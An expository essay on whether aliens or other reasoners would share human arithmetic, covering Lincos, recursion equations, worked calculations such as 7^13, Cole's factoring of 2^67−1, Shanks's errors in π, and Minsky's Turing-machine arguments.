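# Would Alien or Differently Built Reasoners Agree with Humans about Arithmetic?

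## What agreement about arithmetic would require

Philosophers of mathematics have long asked whether arithmetic is a human product or something that any thinking being would arrive at. The question matters in practice for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), because anyone who composes a message for another world has to start from something the receiver already knows. It also applies to reasoners in general. A reasoner is any system that draws conclusions or computes answers, such as a person, an animal, a machine or an imagined being on another planet. We can ask whether each would agree with humans that 2 + 2 = 4, and whether it would agree about a page-long multiplication that serves no purpose.

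Most people expect aliens to agree with humans about arithmetic. The essayist Paul Graham (2022), in *Alien Truth*, holds that the truths of mathematics would be the same everywhere because they are "true by definition". Abdulzada (2025), in *Exploring the Mathematics of Extraterrestrial Minds*, allows that aliens might describe the universe with unfamiliar structures, but expects their natural numbers (the counting numbers) to match ours and so expects them to recognise a run of primes. Universe Today's *Could Bees Be a Model for SETI Searches?* calls it "a foregone conclusion that numbers are the lingua franca of the Universe". Astronomers acted on this belief in 1974, when they beamed a message of 1,679 zeros and ones from the Arecibo radio telescope. Part of it spelled out the numbers from one to ten, according to Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*.

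### Lincos

Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at the University of Utrecht, worked out the belief in far more detail. His book *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse* (1960) describes a language for radio broadcasts to beings who know no human language and cannot see what we point at. He needed to start with a topic they would already understand, so he chose mathematics, which he wrote "may be supposed to be universally known to humanlike intelligent beings" (quoted by Blum in *Book Review*).

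The course begins with numbers because a radio signal can show them. A burst of five short pulses, or "peeps", both names the number five and is an example of five things. Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, stresses that numbers come first only for this reason, not because mathematics has some special purity. A sender with only a transmitter has very little else to show.

Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* reproduces the first lessons. The sender transmits five peeps, an unknown signal, then three peeps, and follows with many more pairs in which the larger number comes first, until the receiver works out that the signal means "greater than". The sender teaches "less than", "equals", "plus" and "minus" in the same way. The sender then equates bursts of peeps with short codes in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, so that five peeps equal 101 and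 the codes can replace the peeps.

A receiver could misunderstand even a simple arithmetic lesson. In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, Freudenthal (1980) imagines a sender who transmits four dots, a signal he writes as POF, two dots, a signal RIK, and six dots. A human would read this as "4 plus 2 equals 6", but a receiver could just as well take POF for "equals" and RIK for "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". This receiver has made no arithmetical mistake, and more examples of the same type would not correct the misreading, since *a* = *c* − *b* whenever *a* + *b* = *c*. Freudenthal's remedy is never to send a sentence with more than one doubtful word, so "4 RIK 4" has to come first.

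According to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026), Freudenthal reversed the schoolteacher's problem of teaching mathematics in a shared language, since his aliens already know the mathematics but lack the language. Bassi points out that the Lincos course deliberately contains no formal definition of a natural number, and that a receiver must bring arithmetical intuitions something like ours. Latronico makes the same point using logic. Examples of "equals" with the numbers one to five do not formally entitle anyone to apply the word to six, so the receiver has to see what the sender means and carry on in the same way.

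Lincos therefore illustrates the belief well but is poor evidence for it. Freudenthal tried his texts on people at conferences. In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he reported that he always succeeded, but conceded that this was not a well-controlled experiment (Freudenthal, 1970). Tighter controls would not have helped much, because his subjects were humans who had presumably all learned arithmetic at school.

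### Four questions

Someone who asserts that aliens would share our arithmetic is answering four questions at once:

- Does the reasoner have the concept?
- Would it get the same answer, supposing that it did the calculation?
- Would it bother to compute?
- Could anyone recognise the agreement?

Agreement about arithmetic requires a reasoner to understand a calculation, be able to do it correctly, choose to do it, and give the answer in a form humans recognize. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the next. For example, a clerk on another planet who can count and multiply may understand a request for 12 times 12 but make a mistake and write down the wrong result. A more careful clerk could reach 144 but might not bother, because her ledgers never go above a hundred and nobody will pay her for the work. If she were paid, she might write 10010000, which is 144 in binary,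 and a human visitor could read it as roughly ten million and decide that the locals cannot multiply.

Some writers on aliens distinguish between whether aliens would share human arithmetic and whether humans could recognise it in their messages. The philosopher Neil Tennant (1998), in *Reply to Hersch and Tragesser on aliens and abstract objects*, can easily imagine aliens who grasp arithmetical truth much as humans do, but he thinks enthusiasts badly underestimate how hard it would be to decode a message from creatures whom nobody can observe in their own surroundings. Similarly, Freudenthal told Lederberg that another civilisation might prefer some relative of 2π or *e* to the versions humans use. Its mathematics would hardly differ, but humans would find the constant harder to spot. He thought a list of primes would be more convincing.

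### Numbers and numerals

The visitor misjudged the clerk by confusing a number with a numeral. A numeral is a written or physical sign for a number. In base ten, the numeral 12 means one ten and two ones. In base two, the columns stand for eight, four, two and one, so 1100 means one eight and one four, which is also twelve. A burst of twelve peeps is a third numeral for the same number. Freudenthal chose binary for Lincos because he saw no reason to assume that rational beings elsewhere have ten fingers and ten toes.

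Matching signs can also conceal a difference in meaning. Two reasoners may both write 1100 while one means twelve and the other eleven hundred. A useful test of whether a fact concerns a number or only its numeral is whether it still holds in another notation. Twelve has two digits in base ten but four in base two, whereas it is divisible by three in every notation because divisibility is a property of the number. Heck (2005) makes the general point that mathematics is a subject matter people use different languages to discuss, in reply to a reader who had heard that mathematics is the only language humans might share with aliens.

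### The rules for adding, multiplying and raising to a power

If agreement does not lie in the signs, it has to lie in what a reasoner does with the numbers. Mathematicians define the usual operations from a single simpler one, the successor, which leads from any number to the next. Write S(*n*) for the successor of *n*. Starting from 0, the names 1, 2, 3 and 4 then abbreviate S(0), S(1), S(2) and S(3). Three pairs of rules, the recursion equations, do the rest (*a*^*b* stands for *a* to the power *b*):

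```
Addition:         a + 0 = a        a + S(b) = S(a + b)
Multiplication:   a × 0 = 0        a × S(b) = (a × b) + a
Exponentiation:   a^0 = 1          a^S(b) = (a^b) × a
```

The left-hand equation in each pair gives the result when the second number is 0. The right-hand equation gives the result for the successor of *b* once the result for *b* is known. Multiplication thus comes down to repeated addition, exponentiation to repeated multiplication, and all three in the end to taking successors. Here is 2 + 2, worked out one step at a time:

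```
2 + 2 = 2 + S(1)        because 2 is S(1)
      = S(2 + 1)        right-hand equation for addition
      = S(2 + S(0))     because 1 is S(0)
      = S(S(2 + 0))     right-hand equation for addition
      = S(S(2))         left-hand equation for addition
      = S(3)            because 3 is S(2)
      = 4               because 4 is S(3)
```

Each line replaces one expression with another that is equal to it under a rule. A machine or a patient child could do the same without knowing what the numbers are for, and nobody needs to look at two apples and two more apples to check the result.

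### Closed computations and general claims

A closed computation is an arithmetic question about particular numbers that a finite calculation settles, such as the value of 7 to the power 13. The calculation is tedious, but it ends, because the equations for exponentiation turn the power into thirteen multiplications by 7, the equations for multiplication turn those into additions, and the equations for addition turn those into steps of adding 1.

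A general claim, unlike a closed computation, concerns all numbers, or the existence of some number with no limit on how far one must search for it. Freudenthal's course moves almost seamlessly from one to the other. To teach the idea of a variable, he sends 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, then 3 + 11 = 11 + 3 and a few more, and finally 3 + A = A + 3. Every sum with particular numbers is a closed computation, which the recursion equations settle. The last formula, if read as true for every A, is a general claim, and no finite number of completed sums can establish it.

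To prove that *a* + 3 equals 3 + *a* for every number *a*, a reasoner needs a further principle, induction: if 0 has some property, and if S(*a*) has it whenever *a* does, then every number has it. Three uses of the right-hand equation for addition and one of the left-hand turn *a* + 3 into S(S(S(*a*))), so it is enough to show that 3 + *a* also equals S(S(S(*a*))). This holds for 0, because 3 + 0 is 3, which is S(S(S(0))). Suppose it holds for *a*. Then 3 + S(*a*) is S(3 + *a*), which is S(S(S(S(*a*)))), so it also holds for S(*a*). By induction, it holds for every number.

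A reasoner could have the recursion equations but lack induction. It would agree with humans about every such sum it tried, but have no view, or no proof, about all such sums in general. Narens (1997) thinks a similar division matters for aliens. He grants that a technological species would need ways to add, multiply and compare individual numbers, but doubts that it would also need the set of all natural numbers. He offers a mathematical system that has those operations without that set.

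### The case for agreement and the case against

Those who expect agreement can argue from the equations, which don't refer to fingers, brains or motives. Mathematicians can prove that once a reasoner accepts these equations, every closed computation has exactly one correct result. A reasoner that reports a different result has either made a mistake or followed different rules. Neither is a real disagreement, because checking removes mistakes and a reasoner following different rules isn't adding, much as someone who moves a rook diagonally hasn't discovered a new fact about chess. This is probably the best way to understand Graham's phrase about truth by definition. Some defenders also argue that reasoners will find the rules for themselves. *Counting on Beauty* (Lemarchand, 2008) summarises the view of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, that every evolving intelligence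 will encounter certain ideas, including arithmetic, that are much simpler than others with similar uses.

Sceptics question the condition "once a reasoner accepts them". A mind adrift in a fluid, with no separate objects around it, might never have a use for the successor. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram (2021), in *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, thinks it "not so clear" that even aliens who arrive by starship must have numbers. Physics may not require the concept either. Skeptical Inquirer (2026) cites the philosopher Hartry Field, who built a theory of gravitation without numbers. A reasoner's purposes matter as much as its concepts. In an interview, *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2016) described an enormous space of possible computations from which each civilisation samples a few, depending on its history. He said that François Viète, the sixteenth-century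 pioneer of algebra, would probably have made nothing of binary numbers, though they look basic today. Viète would still have agreed with any modern programmer about 12 times 12, so the example shows only that able mathematicians can pass over a notation that others find obvious. A reasoner might pass over multiplication in the same way.

Lemarchand takes the sceptical worries seriously and notes that some aliens may live where survival requires neither science nor technology. But he argues that SETI's radio astronomers need only consider aliens who build radio or laser transmitters, and that the engineering involved makes it likely that such aliens share some concepts with humans. This is a reasonable defence of Freudenthal, who wrote for "humanlike" receivers from the start. It gives much less support to the everyday belief, which is supposed to hold even for reasoners that never build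 anything.

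## A large power worked out by unlike methods

The value of 7^13 is a good test of the case for agreement, because it is a closed computation that hardly anyone has memorised and that serves no obvious purpose. A person with a pencil can finish it in a few minutes. The slow method follows the recursion equations for exponentiation and keeps multiplying by 7:

```
7^1  =              7
7^2  =             49
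7^3  =            343
7^4  =          2,401
7^5  =         16,807
7^6  =        117,649
7^7  =        823,543
7^8  =      5,764,801
7^9  =     40,353,607
7^10 =    282,475,249
7^11 =  1,977,326,743
7^12 = 13,841,287,201
7^13 = 96,889,010,407
```

A faster worker notices that 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, squares her way up to 7^8, and then multiplies together the powers she needs:

```
7^2  = 7 × 7             = 49
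7^4  = 49 × 49           = 2,401
7^8  = 2,401 × 2,401     = 5,764,801
7^12 = 5,764,801 × 2,401 = 13,841,287,201
7^13 = 13,841,287,201 × 7 = 96,889,010,407
```

She needs five multiplications where the slow worker needs twelve. For an exponent of one million, she would need 25 and he would need 999,999.

The recursion equations contain no rule about squaring, but she can trust her shortcut because of the law *a*^(*b* + *c*) = *a*^*b* × *a*^*c*, which follows from the equations by induction. The law holds when *c* is 0, because *a*^(*b* + 0) is *a*^*b*, which equals *a*^*b* × 1. If it holds for *c*, then *a*^(*b* + S(*c*)) is *a*^(*b* + *c*) × *a*, which is *a*^*b* × *a*^*c* × *a*, which is *a*^*b* × *a*^S(*c*). So it also holds for S(*c*).

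A third calculation checks the answer without repeating either of the first two. Every power of ten leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9 (10 is 9 + 1, 100 is 99 + 1), so any number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 96,889,010,407 add up to 52, which leaves remainder 7. 7^13 should leave the same remainder, and it does, because 7^3 is 343, which leaves 1, so 7^12 also leaves 1, and multiplying by 7 again gives 7.

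This check is quick but weak. A wrong answer picked at random would pass about one time in nine. Swapping two digits never changes the digit sum, so the check would also miss the error if a worker copied the result as 96,898,010,407. Checking remainders on division by 11 would catch this error, since the true value leaves 2 and the miscopied one leaves 0.

### Lucas, Cole and 2^67 − 1

Mathematicians have also compared unlike methods on a much larger number. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents *n* for which, he claimed, 2^*n* − 1 is prime. The list included 67, and 2^67 − 1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. According to PrimePages' *193707721* (2005), an entry in an online collection of facts about primes, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876, without finding any factors, that this number is composite (a product of smaller numbers).

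The Lucas–Lehmer test, the modern version of Lucas's method, can show that a number has factors without finding any of them. The test starts with 4. Each round squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps only the remainder on division by the number under test. For 2^*p* − 1, where *p* is an odd prime, there are *p* − 2 rounds. The number is prime if the last remainder is 0 and composite otherwise. For 2^5 − 1, which is 31, three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. For 2^11 − 1, which is 2,047, nine rounds give 14, 194, 788, 701, 119, 1,877, 240, 282 and 1,736. The last remainder isn't 0, so 2,047 is composite, although its factors, 23 and 89, appear nowhere in the calculation.

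The factors of 2^67 − 1 came from Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, a paper that Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University read to the American Mathematical Society:

```
2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287
```

Cole first searched for a factor among the numbers up to sixteen million and found none. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, because *x*² − *y*² always splits into (*x* − *y*) × (*x* + *y*). For example, 2,047 is 56² − 33², so it has the factors 56 − 33 = 23 and 56 + 33 = 89. Cole worked out which remainders *x* could leave on division by various small numbers, and this narrowed *x* to the form 1,323,536,760 × *t* + 1,160,932,384. Further elimination left *t* = 287, so *x* is 381,015,982,504 and *y* is 380,822,274,783. Their difference and their sum are the two factors.

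Most people who know of Cole's result know it through a story by the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, published in 1951. In Bell's version, Cole walked to the board without a word, worked out 2^67 − 1, multiplied the two factors by hand, showed that the results matched, and sat down to applause. Bell also wrote that he asked Cole in 1911 how long the work had taken, and that Cole answered "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, found no other source for the three years and no mention of an ovation in the Society's *Bulletin*. He adds that the printed paper contains far more than two multiplications. PrimePages repeats the silent lecture as fact. It may have happened, but the documents show only that Cole read a paper containing the factors on 31 October 1903, the date printed at its head.

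The mathematics doesn't depend on Bell's memory, since anyone can multiply the two numbers. Accounts also differ slightly on what Lucas achieved. Cole wrote only that Lucas's calculations "indicate" that the number is composite, and presumed that Lucas had used his own test. Even on that cautious reading, two very different procedures supported the same conclusion. Mersenne had called the number prime, but Corry considers it obvious that he never checked all the numbers on his list, so his claim was a wrong guess rather than a rival calculation.

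### Why the methods must meet

Agreement between a few methods could be luck, or a habit that human mathematicians share. A short proof rules this out for anyone who uses the recursion equations. Suppose that two reasoners each have an operation that obeys the equations for exponentiation, and call the operations P and Q:

```
P(a, 0) = 1                   Q(a, 0) = 1
P(a, S(b)) = P(a, b) × a      Q(a, S(b)) = Q(a, b) × a
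```

The operations agree when the second number is 0, because both give 1. If they agree at *b*, they agree at S(*b*), because each reasoner multiplies the same number by *a*. By induction, they agree everywhere. This assumes that the two reasoners multiply alike, which the same argument proves when applied first to the equations for addition and then to those for multiplication. A reasoner that distrusts induction can still accept the result for 7^13, since it needs only take the step from *b* to S(*b*) thirteen times.

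Logicians have a stronger result, about everything that a system of axioms can prove. Take the three pairs of recursion equations and add two statements about successors:

- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.

This very weak theory has no induction and cannot even prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all numbers, yet it proves every true closed equation and refutes every false one. Robinson arithmetic, a standard weak theory in logic, has the same two statements and the equations for addition and multiplication, plus the statement that every number except 0 is a successor.

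The proof has two parts. First, the recursion equations turn any closed expression into a plain row of successors, as they turned 2 + 2 into S(S(S(S(0)))). If both sides of an equation end up as the same row, the theory has proved the equation. Second, if the rows differ, the statements about successors produce a contradiction. Take 2 + 2 = 5, which becomes 4 = 5:

```
S(S(S(S(0)))) = S(S(S(S(S(0)))))
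S(S(S(0)))    = S(S(S(S(0))))       different numbers have different successors,
S(S(0))       = S(S(S(0)))          so equal successors come from equal numbers
S(0)          = S(S(0))
0             = S(0)                impossible: 0 is not a successor
```

For 7^13 = 96,889,010,408, the theory would need billions of such lines, but each would be as simple as these.

Any two consistent systems that contain this theory therefore agree on every closed equation. Suppose that one system proves 7^13 = 96,889,010,407 and another proves 7^13 = 96,889,010,408. The second system also contains the weak theory, which refutes the second equation, so it proves both that equation and its denial and is inconsistent. Two consistent systems may still differ on other matters, including infinite sets and general claims that their shared axioms leave open.

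The statements about successors are essential because the equations for addition and multiplication also hold on a twelve-hour clock, where the hour after 11 is 0. The clock breaks the rule that 0 has no predecessor. Seven hours after seven o'clock is two o'clock, so a reasoner that only ever handled hours could consistently accept 7 + 7 = 2, which is false for the natural numbers.

Agreement between systems does not settle whether the order of steps affects the answer. Someone evaluating (1 + 1) × 2 can simplify the bracket first, which gives 2 × 2 and then 4. She can also begin with the multiplication, which turns the expression into ((1 + 1) × 1) + (1 + 1). The bracket now appears twice, so she has more to do, but she still reaches 4.

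Confluence guarantees this. A set of rewriting rules is confluent if, whenever one series of steps leads from an expression to *b* and another leads from it to *c*, some expression *d* can be reached from both *b* and *c*. This is also called the Church–Rosser property, because Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, has it. The recursion equations have it too. The second number in a sum, product or power is either 0 or a successor, so at most one equation applies at any one place. A step in one place may copy or delete an unfinished calculation elsewhere, but it never changes that calculation's result. Since every calculation with these equations also ends, each starting expression has exactly one final result.

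Under some other rules, the answer depends on the order of the steps. If people can subtract in any order in 10 − 4 − 3, those who start on the left get 3 and those who start on the right get 9. Schools teach a convention for such cases, but the recursion equations don't need one because their brackets show what each operation applies to.

None of these proofs has a premise about usefulness. The argument that 2 + 2 has only one value also shows that 7^13 has only one value, whether or not anyone has a use for it. A reasoner's purposes affect whether it does the calculation, but not what the correct result is. Humans sometimes calculate with no practical aim. In 1932, the American mathematician Derrick Henry Lehmer built a machine with rotating wheels and a photoelectric detector to look for factors. Corry describes how it found the factors of 2^93 − 1 in several minutes by trying ten million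 candidates. A person spending six minutes on each candidate, ten hours a day, would have needed almost three hundred years. Lehmer happily admitted that the machine had no practical application.

### How people check record computations

The proofs concern correct calculations, but real calculators make mistakes. From 1850, William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north of England, spent his spare time calculating digits of π. He expected the work to add "little or nothing to his fame as a Mathematician", according to American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014). In 1873 he published 707 decimal places.

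Although π is not a whole number, finding its digits comes down to ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers. Shanks used a formula from 1706 that involves the arctangent, a function that turns the ratio of two sides of a right-angled triangle into an angle:

```
π        = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)
arctan x = x − x^3/3 + x^5/5 − x^7/7 + ...
```

The sums are infinite, but the terms shrink quickly, so a person calculating them can stop once the remaining terms are too small to affect the digits she wants. For arctan(1/5) alone, Shanks calculated 506 terms to 709 decimal places each.

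His figures stood for about seventy years. *Time* wrote that people had accepted them "with unquestioning awe". In 1944 D. F. Ferguson of the Royal Naval College began to recalculate π, using a formula that *Shanks, Ferguson and π* describes as similar to but different from Shanks's. The two values disagreed at the 528th decimal place. Ferguson rechecked his work and the disagreement remained, so he reported it in a letter to *Nature*. By 1947 others had also recomputed both of Shanks's arctangents and found the errors Ferguson had found and some more. They checked their work every hundred places by taking remainders on division by 10^10 + 1. This works like the check with 9, but it would miss a random error only about once in ten billion times.

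Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, worked out where Shanks probably went wrong. One of Shanks's 506 terms is a decimal that repeats every 210 digits, so when he extended the calculation in 1853 he only had to copy digits he already had. He seems to have missed a 0 and shifted everything after it one place to the left. In another term he seems to have dropped five digits. Hayes introduced both errors into a correct calculation of arctan(1/5), and his result matched Shanks's wrong value to the 601st place. Erwin Engert, who also studied Shanks's work, had already found the missing 0.

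Shanks and Ferguson therefore had no real disagreement about π, since Shanks meant to follow the same rules and miscopied a digit. The reconstruction is incomplete, because nobody has explained the error in arctan(1/239), which begins at the 592nd place, or the last digits of arctan(1/5). Later calculators reached other digits, so we have good reason to call these mistakes too. The episode also suggests that usefulness can affect how soon an error is found, though not what the digits of π are. If an engineer had needed the 528th decimal in 1880, someone would probably have caught the error much sooner.

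People who search for record primes now check their own results by a second method. GIMPS (2024), the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, is a volunteer project that looks for primes of the type on Mersenne's list. In October 2024 it announced the largest known prime, 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. A graphics processor in Dublin first found that the number was probably prime, using a Fermat test, which raises a small number to an enormous power and checks the remainder. The exponent has over forty million digits, so multiplying one factor at a time would never finish in practice, but about 136 million squarings are enough. A different model of processor in Texas then confirmed the result with the Lucas–Lehmer test.

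To guard against bugs, volunteers repeated the Lucas–Lehmer test with four programs, on chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. In a report by the online mathematics magazine Plus, Tony Reix, who verified an earlier GIMPS prime, explained that a software or hardware bug could make a composite number look prime, and that the chance was "very low but not null". He used a different program on a different type of machine because two unrelated systems are unlikely to contain the same bug.

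The 2024 checks were not completely independent. One of the four programs is an offshoot of the program that found the prime, and people designed all the chips, which work in binary. The agreement is strong evidence that the number is prime and that the choice of chip makes no difference. It is much weaker evidence about aliens, because a program could count as a check only if its author already accepted the human definition of a prime.

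### A Mersenne prime in the Cosmic Call

People have already sent a number of this type to other stars in the Cosmic Call, a radio message transmitted in 1999 and again in 2003 as a series of pictures filled with invented symbols. The Universe of Discourse's *A message to the aliens, part 3/23 (exponentiation)* (2015) explains that the message's first page introduces the digits and includes a Mersenne prime, written as a power of 2 minus 1. The message doesn't teach the notation for powers until the third page, so a receiver meets the prime before learning how to read it, which breaks Freudenthal's rule of one doubtful word at a time.

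The third page has no special sign for a power. The exponent sits slightly above the line, as in ordinary human notation. One example is 5^3 = 125, a good choice because 3^5 is 243 and 5 × 3 is 15, so only one reading fits. 2^4 = 16 would have been worse, since 4^2 is also 16. The page continues with powers of ten and ends with an approximate value for the square root of 2.

A Mersenne prime has some advantages as a greeting. Written in binary, it is just a row of ones. It is prime in every notation, so receivers could check it in their own, using the Lucas–Lehmer test or one that humans have never thought of. If their arithmetic follows the same rules as ours, they will get the same answer. But the senders' choice is evidence only of what humans expect aliens to recognise, not that aliens have a notion of primes or would bother to test one.

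### The neutrino argument

Every check so far took place in a human head or on a machine that humans built, so a sceptic may suspect that arithmetic is just whatever those heads and machines produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues against this in *Math is Subjunctively Objective* (2008). He imagines a burst of neutrinos changing his brain so that when he pictures two dots joining three dots, he sees six. He would then sincerely say that 2 + 3 = 6. But 2 + 3 would still be 5, he argues, just as "you can't change arithmetic by tampering with a calculator". If "2 + 3" meant only the output of his brain, the neutrinos would have changed the sum.

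The objector replies that when Yudkowsky imagines a damaged version of himself who gets 6, he still uses his undamaged brain to work out what 2 + 3 "really" is in that situation, so he gets 5. On this view, the feeling that the answer exists apart from any brain is an illusion that arises because his brain runs the same calculation whatever situation he imagines.

Yudkowsky accepts this account of why he has the belief but denies that it makes the belief false. He compares a calculator that works out "What is 2 + 3?" with one that works out "What do I output when someone presses 2 + 3?" The second question is circular, so any answer the calculator gave would be right. Yudkowsky says that his brain works on the first question, which is no more about brains than counting the sheep in a field is. He also grants that if the neutrinos had struck, he would insist that 2 + 3 = 6 "independently of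 what anyone thinks".

The damaged and the undamaged Yudkowsky would feel equally sure that their answers held for everyone, so neither could use that feeling to tell who is right. The objector is correct that the thought experiment provides no independent evidence for 5, but a question can still have an answer that doesn't depend on who asks it, as Yudkowsky says, even though everyone must use some brain to look for it. He cites agreement between separate things as evidence. Two sheep and three sheep make five sheep, the same holds for rocks, and a calculator with no neurons predicts both results. Ferguson made this kind of check when he compared his own digits with Shanks's. Such comparisons can reveal a fault in one brain, or a missing 0 in one notebook, only if the other calculations don't share it, so nobody would notice if neutrinos damaged every brain and every calculator in the same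 way.

When the objector asks where the fact that 2 + 3 = 5 exists, if it exists outside Yudkowsky's brain, Yudkowsky answers that he has no idea. Agreement between reasoners doesn't depend on the answer. A commenter on *Math is Subjunctively Objective* treats the sum as a conditional statement that if numbers and addition are defined in the usual way, then 2 + 3 is 5. People can accept this whether they believe that arithmetic describes abstract objects or that it only spells out definitions, and either way they will predict the same result from anyone who adds.

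The weak theory also helps with the damaged Yudkowsky. If he says 2 + 3 = 6 but still accepts the recursion equations and the two statements about successors, a friend can take him through the sum one successor at a time until he reaches 5. The friend can then show him that 5 = 6 leads to 0 = 1, so he has made a mistake by his own rules. If the neutrinos instead changed his rules, so that he now rejects one of the equations for addition, he is no longer adding and the friend has no mistake to point out.

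The second possibility marks the limit of the whole argument. Induction, the weak theory and confluence apply to a reasoner that already uses successors and the recursion equations and does not contradict itself. They guarantee that such a reasoner will get 96,889,010,407 for 7^13 if it finishes the calculation without a slip, whatever its body is made of and whatever it wants. But they give no reason for a reasoner to adopt those rules.

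## Minsky's search through small machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that any evolving mind would arrive at the rules of arithmetic by itself. Part of his argument is economic: every animal has limited time, space and materials, so a mind that solves hard problems needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. The part about arithmetic depends on what he calls the sparseness principle, that if fairly simple processes produce two similar things, those things are probably identical. A search through simple processes therefore shouldn't turn up systems that are almost, but not quite, arithmetic. Minsky thought this would explain why 2 + 2 = 4 seems to need no evidence, and why people who differ in most other ways agree perfectly about numbers. Near the start of the essay, he calls his arguments "very weak".

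### A machine that counts

Minsky's evidence came from Turing machines, the imaginary computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits on one square at a time. It also has a few states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule in a table applies. The rule gives a symbol to write, a direction to move (one square left or right) and the next state. If the table has no rule for that combination, the machine halts.

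One rule is enough for a simple kind of counting: on a square with a 0, write 1, move right, and stay in the same state. On a tape full of 0s, this machine produces a row of 1s that grows by one at every step, like a prisoner's tally. BusyBeaverWiki's *Counter* gives a machine with two states, A and B, that counts in binary:

```
           On a 0                          On a 1
State A    write 1, move right, go to B    write 1, move left, stay in A
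State B    write 0, move left, go to A     write 0, move right, stay in B
```

This machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. The written part of the tape is 1 after one step, 10 after five, 11 after seven and 100 after thirteen. These are the binary numerals for one, two, three and four, although the machine's table doesn't refer to numbers. In state A, the head moves left over any 1s until it finds a 0, and changes it to 1. In state B, it moves back to the right and turns the 1s it passed into 0s. People carry in the same way when they go from 0999 to 1000.

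### What Minsky and Bobrow found

Minsky wanted to explore every possible process, so he began listing Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. He didn't get far, because the number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he found that the first few thousand machines behaved in only a few ways. Some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything more interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, over and over.

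Minsky called these A-machines and regarded them as the seeds of arithmetic. He supposed that B-machines, which count in a similar but not identical way, would appear much further down the list. Even the simplest B-machine would be so complicated that a brain would be unlikely to think of one before finding many A-machines. Since aliens must also evolve, and evolution produces simple things first, they would find the A-machines too.

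The essay leaves out most of what a reader would need to repeat the search. Minsky does not give the number of states or symbols, the exact number of machines, what was on the tapes at the start, how long he and Bobrow ran each machine, or what share were A-machines. A diagram shows a few A's among many X's, with one B near the bottom, but it is only an illustration. He describes no actual B-machine.

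Even "the first few thousand" is ambiguous. In the format of the table above, a machine with two states and two symbols has four entries, each either empty or one of eight instructions, so there are 9^4 = 6,561 such machines. With three states there are 4,826,809, but researchers who leave out duplicates and other machines they don't need get a list of only 5,417. Minsky's number fits either the full two-state list or the shortened three-state one. If he and Bobrow went through the two-state machines in this format, their list included the binary counter.

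### Trying to change arithmetic

Minsky's other evidence comes from attempts to build a number system that is almost ordinary arithmetic. He asks the reader to leave out a number, say 4, so that counting runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and so on.

The equations for addition then give 2 + 2 = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 5. The rest of the old addition table can't stay the same. For example, 2 + 3 used to be 5, but it is the successor of 2 + 2, so it must now be S(5), which is 6. Every larger sum changes in the same way. The number 5 is now twice 2 and therefore even, and so are 7 and 9. The sum 5 + 5 is 9, because 5 is four steps from 0 and 9 is eight.

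The numbers are unchanged, but every numeral from 5 upwards now stands for the number one below its usual value, so a translator needs only to subtract 1 from those numerals. People using this system would write 7^13 = 96,889,010,407 as 8^14 = 96,889,010,408, which expresses the same fact even though it looks like a mistake to us.

Minsky next suggests making two different numbers equal, say 139 and 145. He says that 6 must then be 0, and that 4 + 5 must be 3. This follows if different numbers still have different successors. Since 139 and 145 are equal, their predecessors, 138 and 144, must be equal too, and 139 such steps back lead to 0 = 6. The numbers then cycle like the hours on a six-hour clock, so a sum can be smaller than either of the numbers added.

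This is modular arithmetic, and it is a real change. No translation turns it back into ordinary arithmetic, because it has only six numbers. Like the twelve-hour clock, it is consistent and obeys the usual equations for addition and multiplication. It breaks those for exponentiation if the exponent also goes round the clock:

```
6 = 0, so 2^6 = 2^0 and 64 = 1.  On this clock 64 is 4, so 4 = 1 and 3 = 0.
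3 = 0, so 2^3 = 2^0 and  8 = 1.  With 3 = 0, 8 is 2,    so 2 = 1 and 1 = 0.
```

All the numbers have become equal. Mathematicians avoid this by keeping the exponent as an ordinary number and letting only the result wrap around. The Fermat test used to find the record prime in 2024 works this way.

Minsky grants that such systems have some use in abstract mathematics but calls them "utterly useless for keeping track of real things". That is true for counting sheep, but people use modular arithmetic to keep track of weekdays and hours, and they also used it in remainder checks to catch errors in long calculations.

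He also overlooks another way to make 139 equal 145. We can give up the rule that different numbers have different successors and keep the rule that 0 is not a successor. Counting then runs as usual up to 144 and returns to 139, so 138 and 144 have the same successor. In this system, 6 is not 0, 4 + 5 is still 9, and every calculation with a result up to 144 comes out as usual. We subtract 6 from larger results until they are in the range from 139 to 144, so 7^13 is 139. All three pairs of recursion equations hold, including the pair for exponentiation. This system is very similar to arithmetic but not identical to it, and we can describe it in one sentence.

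As a schoolboy, Minsky had tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. He spent days making up multiplication tables, but every system he found either merged different numbers, such as 1 and 2, or had no signs at all. Suppose the three signs multiply in a cycle, so that the cube of any sign is plus. The system must include a number −1 that cancels 1, and this number must be some sign attached to a positive whole number *n*. Its cube is then *n*^3, but the cube of −1 is −1. So *n*^3 + 1, which is a positive whole number, equals 0.

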